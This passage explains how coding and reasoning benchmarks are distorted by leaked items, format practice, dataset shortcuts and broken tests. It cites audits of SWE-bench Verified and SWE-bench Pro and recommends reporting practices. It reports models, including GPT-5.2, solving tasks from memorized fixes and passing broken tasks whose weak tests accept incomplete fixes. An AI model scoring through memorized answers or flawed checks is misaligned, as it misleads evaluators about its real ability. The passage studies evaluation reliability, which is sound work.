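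About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If an agent could pass those only by luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer with neither would score around 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so real improvement could raise it only slightly.

Prior knowledge did help GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of these, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

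OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to fifteen turns to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some official fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini gave details of both from a problem's identification number alone.

The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much their scores depended on it. OpenAI wrote that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not publish separate accuracy figures for seen and unseen problems. This kind of leak is also hard to avoid, because the fixes are part of popular public projects. A model trained on current Django code has seen the Django fixes even if its developers removed every copy of the benchmark.

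OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed, while others enforced requirements that the model had to guess or already know.

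### Telling the causes of a fall apart

A model may score lower on new or altered items because its training data included the benchmark's items, because it was trained on the format, or because it relies on a shortcut in the dataset. Different changes to the test can help separate these causes. The table gives the expected effect of each change if only one cause is present and difficulty stays the same.

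| Change to the test | Leaked items | Practice at the format | Dataset shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items written in the same way | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| Old items in a new format | Score may hold | Score falls | Score may hold |
| New items without the accidental pattern | Score falls | Score holds | Score falls |

New items written in the same way are therefore a good test for leaks but a poor one for shortcuts. MNLI's new genres and the unseen half of MuSR were both sets of this kind. The gains on MuSR's unseen half cannot come from memory of those items, so Spiesberger and colleagues could separate leaks from the other two causes, but not practice from shortcuts. The fine-tuned models may have learned how to work through a long story or a pattern in how MuSR's makers build a story around its answer, and TrueDetective was too hard to show which.

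Checking whether a base model can recite test items detects only leaks, and it can miss some because a model that recites nothing may still have seen the test. The SWE-bench Verified audit also found leaks, along with faulty grading, which can lower a model's score even when its solutions are correct.

MaxxBench keeps the format of DeepSWE but changes the content, so a model that had only practised the format should not score lower on it. A lower score could come from memorized solutions or from habits tuned to the DeepSWE tasks, and the scores are not enough to tell which. The clearest evidence of practice at a format is still the experiment in which newer models beat older ones on ARC and HellaSwag only when the questions were multiple choice. Researchers need challenge sets such as HANS to detect dataset shortcuts, and none of the 2026 studies of leaks and near-duplicates removed a known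 accidental pattern.

Models' inconsistency complicates some comparisons between original and altered questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across attempts and variants. If a researcher alters only the questions a model got right once and tests it again, it will fail some of them even if the alterations make no difference. Comparing average accuracy on all the original and all the altered questions, as in the MaxxBench test, avoids this problem.

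### What to ask about a score

To judge what a score means for a new task, it helps to know first whether the developer trained the model on the benchmark's training set or on synthetic examples like its items, and whether the developer searched the training data for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. If the developer publishes none of this, having only a few examples in the prompt is no reason to trust the score more.

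How the researchers chose the prompt also matters. Perez and colleagues argued that labelled items used to pick the wording count as training data. So do items used to pick a checkpoint or, for coding agents, the software around the model. When two models have different prompts or software, part of the gap between their scores may come from those differences.

The most useful evidence comes from testing the model on altered or newly written items. A good report of such a test includes the scores on the original and new items, the number of items and attempts, and human accuracy on both versions. With 200 new items and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a fall of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on the main benchmark alone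 then suggests that the model has learned something narrow.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every coding leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the results of any audits, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaned subset of the problems. The second score is especially helpful when that subset is large. If only six of HumanEval's 164 problems remain after cleaning, as with ERNIE, even a perfect score on them is weak evidence, and the reader is better off waiting for new problems.
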